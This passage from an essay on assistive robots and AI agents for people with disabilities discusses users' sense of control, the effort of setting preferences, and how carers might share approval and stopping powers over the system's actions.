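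In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rate how much control they would feel over four imagined household robots. They used a model to estimate how far ratings on a five-point scale fell below those for a robot the participants steered themselves. The drop was 0.9 points for a robot that acts alone as its user has taught it, 1.9 points for one that acts as its manufacturer programmed it, and 2.0 points for one that a professional operates remotely. Setting the rules seems to preserve much of the feeling of control, even when the robot acts alone. But the participants were young people recruited at a university, not a disabled sample, and none of them used the robots.

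#### Settings take effort too

Telling a system what one wants is itself an intervention. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) measured how long ten adults with paralysis took to state their preferences for a kitchen robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it gave notifications. A questionnaire took about 4 minutes. Describing their preferences in their own words took about 6 minutes, but they found it less mentally and physically demanding. Choosing between pairs of options would have taken nearly two hours, because full coverage needed 153 comparisons and they managed about 41 in half an hour.

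The best method depends on how the person enters input. The spoken or written descriptions averaged 73 words, which would take the slower gaze typist 18 minutes to type. He would be better off with the questionnaire, or with three ready-made settings such as "ask rarely", "ask sometimes" and "ask often". If choosing a setting takes 13 seconds, he makes up that time once it spares him a single request.

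A sensible system would start from the average and let the person change it at any time with one selection. It should not treat unanswered requests as a sign that the person wants to be asked less. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences for AI agents in general, also recommends letting users set approval checkpoints and give the AI more or less of the lead at different stages of a task.

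### Carers as second overseers

A carer who can press a button in a second could take over many of the patient's interventions. A diner whom Kashyap and colleagues interviewed suggested that an aide could correct the robot's mistakes or explain what the disabled person had meant. At Ko's meals, a carer refilled the plate and checked whether the robot had dropped anything. An occupational therapist judged that, with the robot, Ko no longer depended on someone to feed him and needed only someone on standby. One of his carers did the laundry while he ate.

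The carers' time also limited when he could use the robot. When he was in a rush, they had no time to set it up, so they fed him themselves. Ko expected them to refuse if set-up took too long, and thought that would be reasonable. The conflict of interest is mild, but it makes the person's choice depend on whether it suits the carer.

The conflict is worse with a software agent, because a carer who answers its requests may see the patient's messages, payments and prescriptions. Some requests may concern the carer, such as a change to their working hours or a complaint to the agency that employs them. Sending requests to a carer also reduces the patient's independence. Both people who used Jenamani and colleagues' robot at home felt more independent and more in control of their meals with it than with their human carers. These users would lose some of that independence and control if the robot's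 questions went to the carer.

Carers often share this concern for independence. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), carers, therapists and relatives agreed that a resident who refuses a therapy session should have the final say, although the paper also reports a view that safety sometimes comes first. However, what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do on a busy morning.

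The power to stop the AI's actions should be separate from the power to approve them, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval. The carer could be allowed to stop any action but approve only the kinds the patient has chosen, such as grocery deliveries. Anything about the carer's own pay, hours or conduct should go to the patient, or to someone else he trusts. Each request should name the person expected to answer it, and return to the patient if the carer has gone home.
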